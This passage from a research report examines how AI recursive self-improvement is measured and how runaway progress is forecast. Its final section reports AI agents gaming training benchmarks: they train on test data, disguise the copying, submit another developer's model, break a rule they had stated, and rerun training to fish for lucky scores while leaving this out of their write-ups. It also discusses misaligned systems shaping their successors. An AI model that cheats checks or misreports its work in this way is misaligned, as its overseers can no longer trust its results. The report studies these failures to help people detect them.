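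The 0.63 overstates how much the grading improved. The starting agents scored 0 because they did not answer in the required format, so part of the gain came from fixing the format. Every group started with this handicap, so the comparison between them is fair, but an unpractised meta agent may have failed mainly because it never fixed the format. Another test started from a good grader that people had built. After 200 rounds, a practised meta agent had raised the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%, but the test included no unpractised meta agent for comparison.

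The advantage of practice also shrank over a longer run. After 200 rounds in which the meta agents could keep editing themselves, practised hyperagents scored 0.64 and unpractised ones 0.61, which is not a significant difference. A strong compounding effect should have widened the lead, unless the test left too little room for it. The human-built grader scored 0.67 on the same test. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues accept that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

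The groups had the same number of rounds but may not have used the same amount of compute. A meta agent can change how often the program calls the model, so a practised one could have used more compute in each round.

### Less work for the next improvement

Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, defines recursive gain by the work that an improvement requires. In simplified notation, let W(r, q) be the least work with which system r can produce an improvement of size q over itself, given a fixed amount of outside information. The step from one system to the next shows recursive gain if the old system helped to produce the new one and

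W(new system, q) < W(old system, q)

The new system also qualifies if it can make a larger improvement than the old one could with the same work and information. Sunehag calls a process recursive self-improvement only if such gains continue from generation to generation. They can't continue forever if the size of the improvement stays fixed. If an improvement first takes 100 steps of computation and each generation cuts at least one step, the number of steps can fall at most 99 times. After that, the gains can continue only if the improvements get larger.

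This criterion can give a different result from the hyperagent test. Sunehag has each system improve on itself, so the job may get harder with every generation, while Zhang, Zhao and colleagues give every improver the same job. Suppose a new system is 1.5 times as skilled as the old one, but its own remaining flaws are twice as hard to fix. On a shared job that takes the old system 100 units of work, the new one needs 67 (100/1.5). To improve itself by the same amount as before, it needs 133 units (100 × 2/1.5). The new system is a better improver even though its next improvement takes more work. We can measure its skill with the shared job, but we need to measure the work of improving itself to judge whether progress can sustain itself.

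Sunehag's criterion is also hard to apply. It requires a scale on which going from 50% to 55% is comparable to going from 60% to 65%, for example, which raises the same problem as the capability indices. W is the least work over every possible set of instructions to the system, so a successful run shows only that W is no higher than the work done in that run. Other instructions may require less. The paper is theoretical and includes no measurements of real AI systems by this standard.

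Sunehag counts human and machine work separately because one can fall while the other rises. If AI cuts the human work per improvement from 100 hours to 40 but uses ten times as much computation, progress speeds up as long as human time was the bottleneck. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic could therefore have occurred even if each improvement now takes more computation than the last.

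### Two invented families of agents

Suppose two agents each start with a score of 40% and rewrite themselves twice. A researcher gives each generation the same outside program to improve, with 100 units of compute, and records the gain.

| Generation | Family A: own score | Family A: gain on the program | Family B: own score | Family B: gain on the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10 points | 40% | 10 points |
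| 2 | 52% | 8 points | 38% | 14 points |
| 3 | 62% | 5 points | 37% | 20 points |

Family A might have filled its scaffold with tips for its own benchmark, which help it solve tasks but distract it when it edits programs. Family B might keep long records of failed edits, which help it plan changes but hinder it on ordinary tasks. A search that always keeps the top scorer would discard family B's second generation, even though it is better at making improvements.

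Suppose the third generations use more compute to raise their own scores and gain as much per unit as they did on the outside program. After 100 units, family A is at 67% and family B at 57%. After 200 units, A is at 72% and B at 77%. B overtakes A after about 167 units, so A is the better choice for someone with less compute than that left. In reality, the gains would probably shrink as the scores rose, which would delay or prevent the crossover.

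### Controls that isolate recursion

Luo and colleagues use the example of a robot that keeps missing a grasp. The robot is a learner, L. A training procedure, P, determines what the robot practises and how it learns from the results, and an improver revises P. J is the robot's success rate on a protected test. Three claims concern the robot and its training.

| Claim | Required comparison |
|---|---|
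| The robot acts better | J(L′) > J(L) |
| Something it retained, A, helps a later learner | J(P(L₀; A)) > J(P(L₀)) |
| A revised procedure teaches better | J(P′(L₀)) > J(P(L₀)) |

The robots in each comparison must start from the same learner, L₀, have the same budget, and differ only in the component under test.

Recursion requires two more comparisons. Let I₀ be an improver before it has learned from a series of repairs, and I₁ the same improver afterwards. Both see new failures, F, and each designs a training procedure. In slightly simplified notation, the first condition is

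J(I₁(F)) > J(I₀(F))

The knowledge gained from earlier repairs must lead to procedures that train better robots. For the second condition, the improver I₁ revises itself twice from the same records. It makes I₂ with its new knowledge available and I₂* with that knowledge withheld. Then

J(I₂(F)) > the larger of J(I₁(F)) and J(I₂*(F))

The frozen-knowledge control withholds the new knowledge from the improver. Suppose robots trained under I₁ succeed 70% of the time, those under I₂ 76%, and those under I₂*, the control, 75%. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the new knowledge would appear to add 6 points. The control shows that it added only 1, because the improver could have gained the other 5 without it. This control is fairly easy to run when the knowledge is in a file, but researchers can't simply leave the knowledge out when it is in the improver's weights.

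A fixed-improver control keeps the original improver throughout while everything else can change. It shows whether revising the improver helped, but not which knowledge made the difference. In the hyperagent study's version of this control, the original meta agent made every edit, and the median scores were 0 on paper review and 0.21 on robot rewards, compared with 0.71 and 0.37 for the full system. The transfer to maths grading comes close to testing the first condition. The second remains untested, because testing it would require practised meta agents to write their own successors with and without their stored lessons.

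### Why such experiments are rare

Measuring an improver once requires running a whole search. Comparing four sets of transferred parts took 20 searches of 50 rounds each, or about 1,000 new agents. Testing the second condition would require another generation on each side. For robots, Luo and colleagues note that every revision of a procedure requires at least one round of training with physical trials, which take time and wear out the hardware.

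Random variation also matters more here than in an ordinary comparison of scores. With three generations that score s₁, s₂ and s₃, the change in the gain is

(s₃ − s₂) − (s₂ − s₁) = s₃ − 2s₂ + s₁

If each generation solves about half of 100 separate tasks, each score has a standard error of 5 points, and the change from one gain to the next has a standard error of about 12 points (√6 × 5). Reducing that 12-point error to 1 point would take 15,000 tasks per generation. Three generations also provide only one such change, which is too few to distinguish a trend from chance.

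Checking candidate changes takes a lot of computation, even outside studies of recursion. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *The RSI Tax*, gave six methods the same series of tasks and scored each task before the agent could learn from it. They define the RSI Tax as all the tokens (pieces of text that the model reads or writes) used to improve the agent, including those used on rejected changes. The table shows five of the methods on 89 command-line tasks, using the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

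| Method | Tasks solved | Tokens for tasks | Tokens for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 69.7% | 186 million | 0 |
| One short note | 78.7% | 214 million | 0.3 million |
| Meta-Harness | 77.5% | 184 million | 578 million |
| RRSI | 74.2% | 187 million | 418 million |
| EvoSkill | 71.9% | 182 million | 716 million |

The last three methods generate candidate changes and test them. Across two models and two sets of tasks, they always used more tokens on improvement than on the tasks themselves. Testing took about three-quarters or more of the improvement tokens, and between 24% and 53% of the improvement tokens went to changes that no later task used. The simplest method revises one short note about recent failures after every four tasks and tests nothing. It solved at least as many tasks as each of the other three in every setting and used about two-thirds fewer tokens in total.

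In the table, the note beats Meta-Harness by only one task, so the difference in token use is much better established than the difference in accuracy. The short series of tasks also favours methods that use few tokens to search for improvements. Meta-Harness used about 0.34 million fewer tokens per task than the note did. If it stopped searching and kept that saving, it would recover the tokens used in its search after about 1,700 tasks, but the study had only 89. The study measures the agents' performance and token use, not whether their improvers got better. The self-improvement method that used the fewest tokens in total, rewriting the note, never changes its own procedure, so it is not recursive under the strict definition.

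### Beyond scaffolds

All of these agents had fixed weights, as did the agent in Dream-RSI, a system that *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes. Dream-RSI uses records of past discoveries to practise and improve its exploration strategies, but it leaves the underlying coding agent unchanged. Fan and colleagues let a model edit its own weights, but no edited model made the next edit.

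Machine learning research provides stronger evidence for better training procedures than for better improvers. Luo and colleagues cite DiscoRL, which learned a rule for updating reinforcement-learning agents that also worked on unseen benchmarks. The rule changes how weights are trained, but the search that found it stayed the same. In robotics, RoboCat adapts a general control system to a new task, then uses the adapted system to produce training data for the next general system. Luo and colleagues conclude that physical studies support the three claims about robots and their training. Some studies also change the improver's knowledge or tools, but none isolates a gain due to recursion.

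For AI laboratories, the closest thing to a test of whether a system has become better at making further improvements is METR's pilot, which compared Claude Fable 5 with the older Claude Opus 4.6 on a fixed research task. By Sunehag's accounting, the newer model reduced the human work needed for the same improvement. But the pilot did not hold machine work fixed and could not show how much earlier Claude models had contributed to Fable 5. A laboratory could run a cleaner test by giving several successive models the same old training script, the same chips and no human help. It would still need a separate estimate of how much each model had helped build the next.

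## How does the choice of measure change forecasts of runaway progress?

Forecasters can use the same history of AI progress to predict explosive growth or a slowdown, depending on how they measure gains in efficiency and how much research they think a more capable model adds. Progress runs away only if its pace keeps rising, so a doubled pace does not by itself show that growth will be explosive. Forecasters on both sides often use similar equations but disagree about numbers that AI companies have not published.

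### A minimal model

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and R the research input, meaning labour and compute combined. Then

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra research helps. If λ is 0.6, doubling the research input makes efficiency grow about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the research input stays the same, growth slows by 29% each time efficiency doubles.

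Suppose AI does all the research and R rises in proportion to A, perhaps because doubling efficiency lets a laboratory run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β), so growth speeds up if λ/β is greater than 1. The table shows two cases in which the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
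| λ/β | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| Second doubling takes | 5.6 months | 6.9 months |
| Sixth doubling takes | 4.2 months | 12 months |
| Eleventh doubling takes | 3 months | 24 months |
| Time to a 1,024-fold gain | 3.7 years | 10 years |

After two doublings, the two cases are still less than six weeks apart, a difference that would be very hard to detect in real data.

In the first case, the doublings shorten so fast that the formula reaches infinity after seven and a half years. That result assumes that every improvement helps research immediately. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time each feedback cycle takes rapidly approaches zero. If training and testing a new model always takes at least a month, progress could still be faster than exponential but would stay finite.

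### The same formula with different data

Nobody can observe λ/β directly, but if efficiency and research input have both grown at steady rates, it equals the return on research described earlier, which is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research input has tripled every year. The table combines that figure with some of the efficiency estimates discussed earlier.

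| Estimate of efficiency growth | Growth per year | λ/β | If AI did all the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, pretraining | 2.1× | 0.7 | Growth slows |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, pretraining | 2.7× | 0.9 | Growth slows |
| Cunningham and colleagues' assumption | 3× | 1.0 | Growth stays steady |
| Epoch AI, all stages of training | 10× | 2.1 | Growth speeds up |
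| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, upper figure | 60× | 3.7 | Growth speeds up |

Someone would therefore predict a slowdown if they counted only pretraining, but an explosion if they counted every stage of training. The last row deserves the least weight because it describes developers who are catching up, but the choice between 3-fold and 10-fold is harder to dismiss.

### What counts as acceleration?

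Many capability scales are roughly logarithmic. At the earlier rate of 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute, a steady gain of 15 points a year corresponds to effective compute growing tenfold annually. If effective compute rises from 1 to 10, 100 and then 1,000, the score might go from 130 to 145, 160 and 175. The yearly gain stays at 15 points on the index, but the yearly gain in effective compute grows tenfold each year.

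Counting in units of compute can make progress look explosive even when its growth rate is falling. In the case with β = 0.8, the first doubling adds 1 unit of efficiency in six months, and the sixth adds 32 units in twelve months. The absolute gain per month is 16 times as large, although the growth rate has halved. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem by defining acceleration as a rise in the growth rate, which would appear as a steepening line on a logarithmic index.

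Some measures miss progress altogether. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic recently shared their companies' figures for it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At 6.5 points per 2.7-fold increase in effective compute, that gap corresponds to about a 30-fold increase. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning after pretraining, so a forecaster who extrapolated loss alone would have seen no improvement between the two models.

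### The links in the feedback loop

The minimal model assumes that AI's contribution to research rises in step with efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues replace this assumption with a chain. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Progress accelerates without growth in outside inputs if

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

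The return to research is λ/β in the minimal model, set at 1. The effect of efficiency on capability is the 6.5 ECI points. The effect of capability on research effort must then exceed 1/6.5, or 0.15, so each extra ECI point has to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9% per point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift, which works out to about 9% growth per point. On these numbers, the loop is a little more than half as strong as it needs to be for runaway progress.

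This conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. If efficiency grows 10-fold a year instead of 3-fold, the return to research is 2.1 and the requirement falls to about 7% per point, below the estimated 9%. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift behind that estimate is very likely too high, and it covers only labour. If labour and compute matter equally, four times the labour is worth only twice the research effort, which lowers the estimate to 4.4% per point.

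An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Suppose the first 10 points multiplied research effort by only 1.3 and the last 6 multiplied it by 3.1. The total increase is still about fourfold, but the recent gain is 21% per point, well above the requirement. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be growing, and two of them write in a METR note that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

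The effect of capability on research effort is the least known of the three numbers. The paper has "almost no evidence" for it, because studies of uplift rarely report how much more capable the newer model was. Randomised comparisons of two models would help. METR's small November pilot compared Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Fable 5 and found a 1.8-fold gain. That would amount to 15% per point only if the models were about four ECI points apart, or a smaller gap after accounting for the compute that research also needs.

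Company accounts offer another way to estimate this number. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, the share it spends on running AI researchers indicates how much they contribute. Cunningham and colleagues multiply that share by a factor that compares making AI researchers better with running more of them. Estimates derived from a 2023 study put this factor between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, a company would have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold, and at 0.15 it would have to spend essentially all of it. These estimates are out of date, and no laboratory has published the share of its research budget that it spends on running AI researchers.

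The paper asks laboratories to report how much of their research spending goes to staff, experiments, data and running AI researchers. It also asks how much new methods save at several scales of compute, how well AI does on real training problems and what share of technical advances it produces. One request would take little effort to meet, since a laboratory would only need to ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If doubling both helps far more than doubling either one, a shortage of compute would hold back even very productive AI researchers.

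The chain also leaves out money. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make the next models better. In an extended version of the model, adding this economic loop can produce runaway progress when the software loop is too weak to do so alone, so a forecaster who looks only at algorithms would miss it.

### Self-amplification before the curve bends

Mikhail Burtsev reaches a similar condition by another route in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. He borrows the idea of a reproduction number, which in epidemiology is the number of people each infected person goes on to infect:

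reproduction number = χ × a / σ

The reproduction number is χa/σ, where a is how much an extra unit of AI capability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, integration and training, and σ is how much harder the extra unit makes further progress. If one more unit could raise later productivity by 30%, half of that gain survives, and further progress gets 10% harder, the reproduction number is 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.1 = 1.5. Because this is above 1, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next.

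Burtsev argues that a laboratory can cross this threshold before anyone sees the capability curve bend, because amplification is slow just above 1. Suppose that the number is 1.1, that growing difficulty alone would cut research productivity by about 40% a year, and that an improvement takes six months to lead to better research. By his approximation, a small extra gain then grows by about 4% a year. Nobody could detect growth that slow in an estimate as uncertain as METR's for Anthropic.

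A laboratory may also progress quickly without any self-amplification. In Burtsev's simplest model, more chips and staff speed up progress but leave the reproduction number unchanged. Weak feedback can still matter a great deal. In one of his simulations, the reproduction number never reaches 1, yet AI's help brings the second capability milestone forward from year 96 to year 74. The settings are invented, so the dates are not forecasts.

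The number can also fall back below 1 as the remaining ideas get harder, and stay there until a scientific breakthrough opens up new ones. A short period of acceleration is therefore weak evidence about how far the process will go.

Measuring only one laboratory can also give the wrong answer. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each passes gains worth another 0.4 to the other through publications, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Their combined reproduction number is 1.1. An audit of either laboratory alone, however thorough, could not detect this amplification. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* describes AI progress in much this way, as the work of many people and specialised tools rather than of one system that rewrites itself.

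Burtsev therefore wants researchers to estimate a, χ and σ over successive development cycles, along with the length of a cycle and the transfer between laboratories. Existing data are not enough to determine a, χ or σ, so researchers can use his criterion to decide what to measure but not yet to make a forecast.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra argues that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads within a year to superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. METR's estimate that the pace has roughly doubled is not enough to support this conclusion. If each normal year's worth of progress doubles the pace again, the next one takes six months, the one after that three months, then six weeks, and the whole series fits into twelve months. If the pace instead stays at double, twelve months bring only two normal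 years of progress.

Other forecasters also now expect earlier dates. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's effect on progress is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid takeoff. They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. As recently as August, the most bullish member of the team gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes two reactions to the same report: the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030.

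According to Lorica, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This supports Cotra's case, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the point the extrapolation depends on most.

### Naam's case against a runaway loop

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI helps to improve AI but estimates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest and that each further step takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be necessary just to keep up the present pace.

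Naam cites the model of Cunningham and colleagues. Their own figures imply that the loop falls short of runaway progress by a factor of less than two. Much of such a gap can come from the choice of uplift estimate. If Redwood Research's estimate of 1.55 replaces the staff's fourfold uplift, each ECI point adds only 2.8% to research effort, and the loop falls short by a factor of between five and six.

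One of Naam's arguments, written in September before METR's report, was that there were no signs of acceleration. That argument is now much weaker. His other arguments still hold, because AI can raise the pace without making the loop self-sustaining. Cotra and Naam agree that AI must keep getting more useful just to maintain a given pace. They disagree about whether it will get more useful fast enough to increase the pace.

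Forecasts also differ depending on which measure of capability they use. Naam compares the task lengths in the *AI 2027* scenario with the length of tasks that AI completes in real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's task lengths are more than 110 times those at either company. Task length at OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario predicted. A forecast based on internal work rather than benchmark tasks would put the automation of research considerably later.

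### Compute and data

Compute could limit the self-improvement loop because researchers need it to test ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily labour can replace research compute, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

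Extra compute may also explain part of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, notes that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. By one formula, doubling the usual amount would speed up overall progress 1.24-fold, which is about a third of a doubling on a log scale. Tadepalli roughly expects extra experiment compute to explain half of the doubling, which would require Anthropic to have used about three times as much as its usual trend predicts. That is possible, and Anthropic could settle the question by publishing how much compute it used for experiments.

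Tadepalli also doubts the high uplift figures. He calculates that if AI made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of them to giving up its best models. OpenAI asked its own researchers how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep frontier AI, and the median answer was 40%. Tadepalli converts this into an uplift of about 1.3. This question is better than asking people how many times faster AI makes them, but it compared frontier AI with the older model GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, so 1.3 understates the total uplift.

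The earlier finding that many methods save compute only in large training runs is another objection to a runaway loop. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees in principle but thinks the effect is small, given how companies probably measure progress. In his hypothetical example, a new design improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small run and 4-fold in a run with 100,000 times the compute. Somebody who compares the two runs would credit the algorithm with a large gain that came from scale. If a company measures its progress every few months, while its compute only doubles, scale adds about 8% to the benefit of the same design. The objection therefore applies more to estimates that span a decade than to a laboratory's recent internal figures, which outsiders can't see.

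Data could be a bottleneck if most algorithmic progress is actually progress in data. Cunningham and colleagues think that better filtering of web text may be a one-time gain, whereas companies can keep producing practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and AI could help design them. Training on such tasks works best where a program can check the answers, so AI might get much better at optimising algorithms without acquiring the judgement needed for a major breakthrough. For the same reason, Tadepalli says METR's report is evidence about the automation of AI research but not about superintelligence in other fields.

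Even a strong software loop would face obstacles outside the laboratory. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such setbacks matter most if progress still depends on growing compute.

### Which measure suits which threat?

Runaway progress is dangerous for several reasons, and a measure that gives early warning of one danger can miss another entirely.

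| Threat | Most useful measures | Measures that would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Progress too fast for oversight | Rate of progress; the gap between the oversight that research needs and gets | A single capability score; GDP |
| One developer pulls far ahead | Differences between companies' best internal models | Public benchmark scores; revenue |
| Dangerous skills arrive early | Separate tests of each skill | Broad indices; compute saved; GDP |
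| Misaligned systems shape their successors | Sabotage tests; the decisions AI makes without review | Every measure of capability or pace |

Progress per unit of calendar time is the measure that matters for oversight, because people and institutions do not speed up with the models. If a laboratory needs six months to test a model and fix the problems it finds, it falls behind by half a year's normal progress at the old pace and by a full year's at double the pace. People would have more time to prepare for a high score reached slowly than for a lower score reached suddenly.

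A developer's lead depends on how fast its rivals improve. If the leader gains 30 index points a year and a rival gains 15, the gap widens by 15 points a year. Public scores can miss this because, like revenue, they leave out unreleased models. Tadepalli takes Google DeepMind's recent return to the lead as evidence against a permanent lead for its competitors, but concedes that a gap between internal models probably remains.

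Broad indices are poor at detecting individual dangerous skills. In an equally weighted average of 40 tests, a jump from 20% to 80% on one test raises the average by only 1.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues expect any acceleration to be strongest on tasks that are easy to check. Hacking is partly such a task, since a program can often check whether an attack has worked. A 50% time horizon can also understate the danger, because an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success.

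Misaligned systems, meaning systems with goals their developers did not intend, are the hardest case. An AI that helped train its successor could pass on such goals while every benchmark score went up. This could happen at a laboratory whose pace had hardly changed, if it let AI choose the training data and nobody checked. Progress can also be fast while the risk is still low, as METR found plausible for Anthropic's July models. Measuring recursive gain would not help much either, because it covers how well a system improves its successor at a chosen task but not what the successor will try to do.

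## What happens when the measure becomes the training signal?

Training a research agent to raise a number makes it better at raising that number, and often improves its research too. But the agent can raise the number by cheating, and training makes whatever worked more common. Some evidence suggests that a model can also learn to work out what its grader rewards, even when its developers want something else. This matters most if the model then helps train its successor.

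### What each number rewards

Developers can use a measure to select agents, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does when it favours high-scoring agents as parents of new ones. They can also use it as the reward in reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a system that produces many practice tasks in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. A model can then train on records of agents doing these tasks.

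*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier experiments in automated research. Most score the agent on training loss, training speed or the performance of a model it has trained. In a few, people or AI models grade the agent's papers.

| Number | What raises it | What earns nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss (error in predicting unseen text) | Small changes that help within a short run | Methods that need a longer run; safety |
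| Training time saved | Faster code and better settings | Knowing why a change works |
| Score of the model the agent trains | Practice data that resemble the test | The model's other abilities; refusing harmful requests |
| A grader's verdict on a paper | Whatever looks rigorous to the grader | Results whose value appears years later |

Training can eliminate work that takes time but isn't rewarded. Suppose an agent runs a safety check in half of its attempts. Those attempts meet the deadline 40% of the time, and the others 60%. If training makes the agent reproduce the mix of attempts that met the deadline, the share with a safety check falls from 50% to 40% in one round, although nobody penalised the check. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proves a related result for a formal model, in which selection in a sandbox favours an agent that always puts the task first, whatever goals its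 designers gave it, because selection acts only on behaviour.

Time limits similarly discourage ideas that take longer to show benefits. If one method adds 3 points within ten hours and another loses 2 points at first but adds 20 after a month, an agent trained on ten-hour tasks will learn to prefer the first.

### Agents that train other models

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents four small language models that had only been pretrained. In each run, an agent had ten hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, to raise one model's score on one of seven benchmarks. The agent had internet access but started without code or training data. Before this training, the models averaged 7.5%. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average to 23.2%, while the developers' own post-trained versions averaged 51.1%.

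Much of the agents' gain probably came from teaching the models to answer in the right format. The untrained models reached 18.1% when the prompt included a few solved examples. All the agents also stuck to familiar methods, mainly supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. Only Claude agents added any reinforcement learning.

The agents did best on narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling (writing correct commands for software tools), compared with 67% for Google's own version. But Google had trained a general assistant, while the agent had optimised for that one test, and nobody measured what else the agent's model could do.

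Newer agents have narrowed the overall gap. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports an average of 36.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the four models, Qwen3-4B, compared with 44.8% for the official version. Sol beat the official version at function calling, 93.5% to 84.0%, but scored only 13.6% on creative writing, against 49.2%. A program can check a function call exactly, which makes function calling much easier to practise than creative writing.

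Some of the agents cheated. The rules banned training on test questions and submitting a different model. An AI judge checked every run, and a run that broke the rules got the untrained model's score. When Rank and colleagues added more agents to the study, the judge raised 23 flags for test material in the training data. Opus 4.6 received 12 of them over 84 runs. In one case, it copied test problems and renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot. MiniMax M2.5 loaded an entire test and repeated it ten times. Kimi K2.5 failed to train its model and submitted the developer's finished version instead.

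GPT-5.1 Codex Max broke a different rule. Early in one run, it wrote that it must not use OpenAI's paid service to generate training data. After about four more hours of failed attempts, it used the service for this anyway, probably because the rule was no longer in its context window.

Rank and colleagues suspect that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, because the top-scoring agent was flagged for cheating most often. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score, 21.6%, and was never flagged. The judge may also have missed some cheating or flagged legitimate work.

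### How training could spread cheating

PostTrainBench only tested these agents. If a laboratory trained a model on the successful runs, any cheating that the judge missed would become more common. Suppose that 5% of an agent's attempts cheat, that cheating succeeds 90% of the time and that honest work succeeds 30% of the time. After each round, the agent behaves as it did in its successful attempts:

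new share of cheating = old share × (success rate of cheating / average success rate)

| Rounds of training | Attempts that cheat | Measured success | Success of honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 33% | 30% |
| 1 | 14% | 38% | 30% |
| 2 | 32% | 49% | 30% |
| 3 | 59% | 65% | 30% |
| 4 | 81% | 79% | 30% |

Measured success more than doubles, although the agent has become no better at the task. A judge that catches half of the cheating only slows its spread, because cheating still succeeds 45% of the time, more often than honest work. The judge has to catch more than two-thirds of the cheating to make it the less rewarding option. In real training, the steps are smaller and the agent usually gets better at the task too.

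The formula is a simple case of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If successful behaviour is copied in proportion to its reward, then

change in a trait's average = covariance of reward and trait / average reward

The covariance is positive if attempts with the trait tend to earn more reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this equation on reinforcement learning. In a toy experiment that rewarded only the quality of an action, a separate trait spread when it happened to correlate with high quality and became rarer when it correlated with poor quality. A trait that appeared in none of the attempts could not spread. To predict an agent's habits, developers therefore need to know both the reward rule and which habits tend to accompany success.

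### Open-ended research

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether agents could invent a post-training technique that improved on a strong existing one. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention that neither agent had seen, in which a model learns from its own mistakes.

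On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and part of its score came from breaking the rules. After correcting for both, Epoch put the figure at 15%. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that a lucky result would look like progress. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also gave detailed descriptions of mechanisms that had little effect, and barely credited the earlier work behind those mechanisms. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking (raising a score without doing the intended task), but they can't tell how much was deliberate and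 how much was confusion.

Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, but no score to raise. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for chips. The original authors graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. On a scale from 1 to 6, the agent's papers got a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But they dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours, after small and unconvincing tests. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way on one of the questions, although it ran out of money after about two days.

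Unlike Epoch, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents gave up attractive claims that the evidence contradicted, but they put too much weight on the most lenient AI reviewer and cited its approval in their final reports.

Training mainly on tasks with checkable answers could explain this mixture of good engineering and poor judgement, but neither experiment tested that explanation by comparing agents with different training. Epoch used only one invention, and Kirgis and colleagues only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and some of the team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, as they acknowledge.

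An obvious next step would be to train agents on the verdicts of an AI reviewer. Kirgis and colleagues think a reliable one could bring rapid progress. The reviewer in their study rejected every draft and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have reached the same verdicts.

### Learning to please the grader

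A model that aims to do what its developers intend and a model that aims for a high grade behave the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to tell them apart.

1. They make two copies of a model.
2. They train one copy on invented documents which state that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents state the reverse.
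3. Both copies get a task that they can complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.
4. The difference in how often they break the promise shows how much the model cares about the grader's preference.

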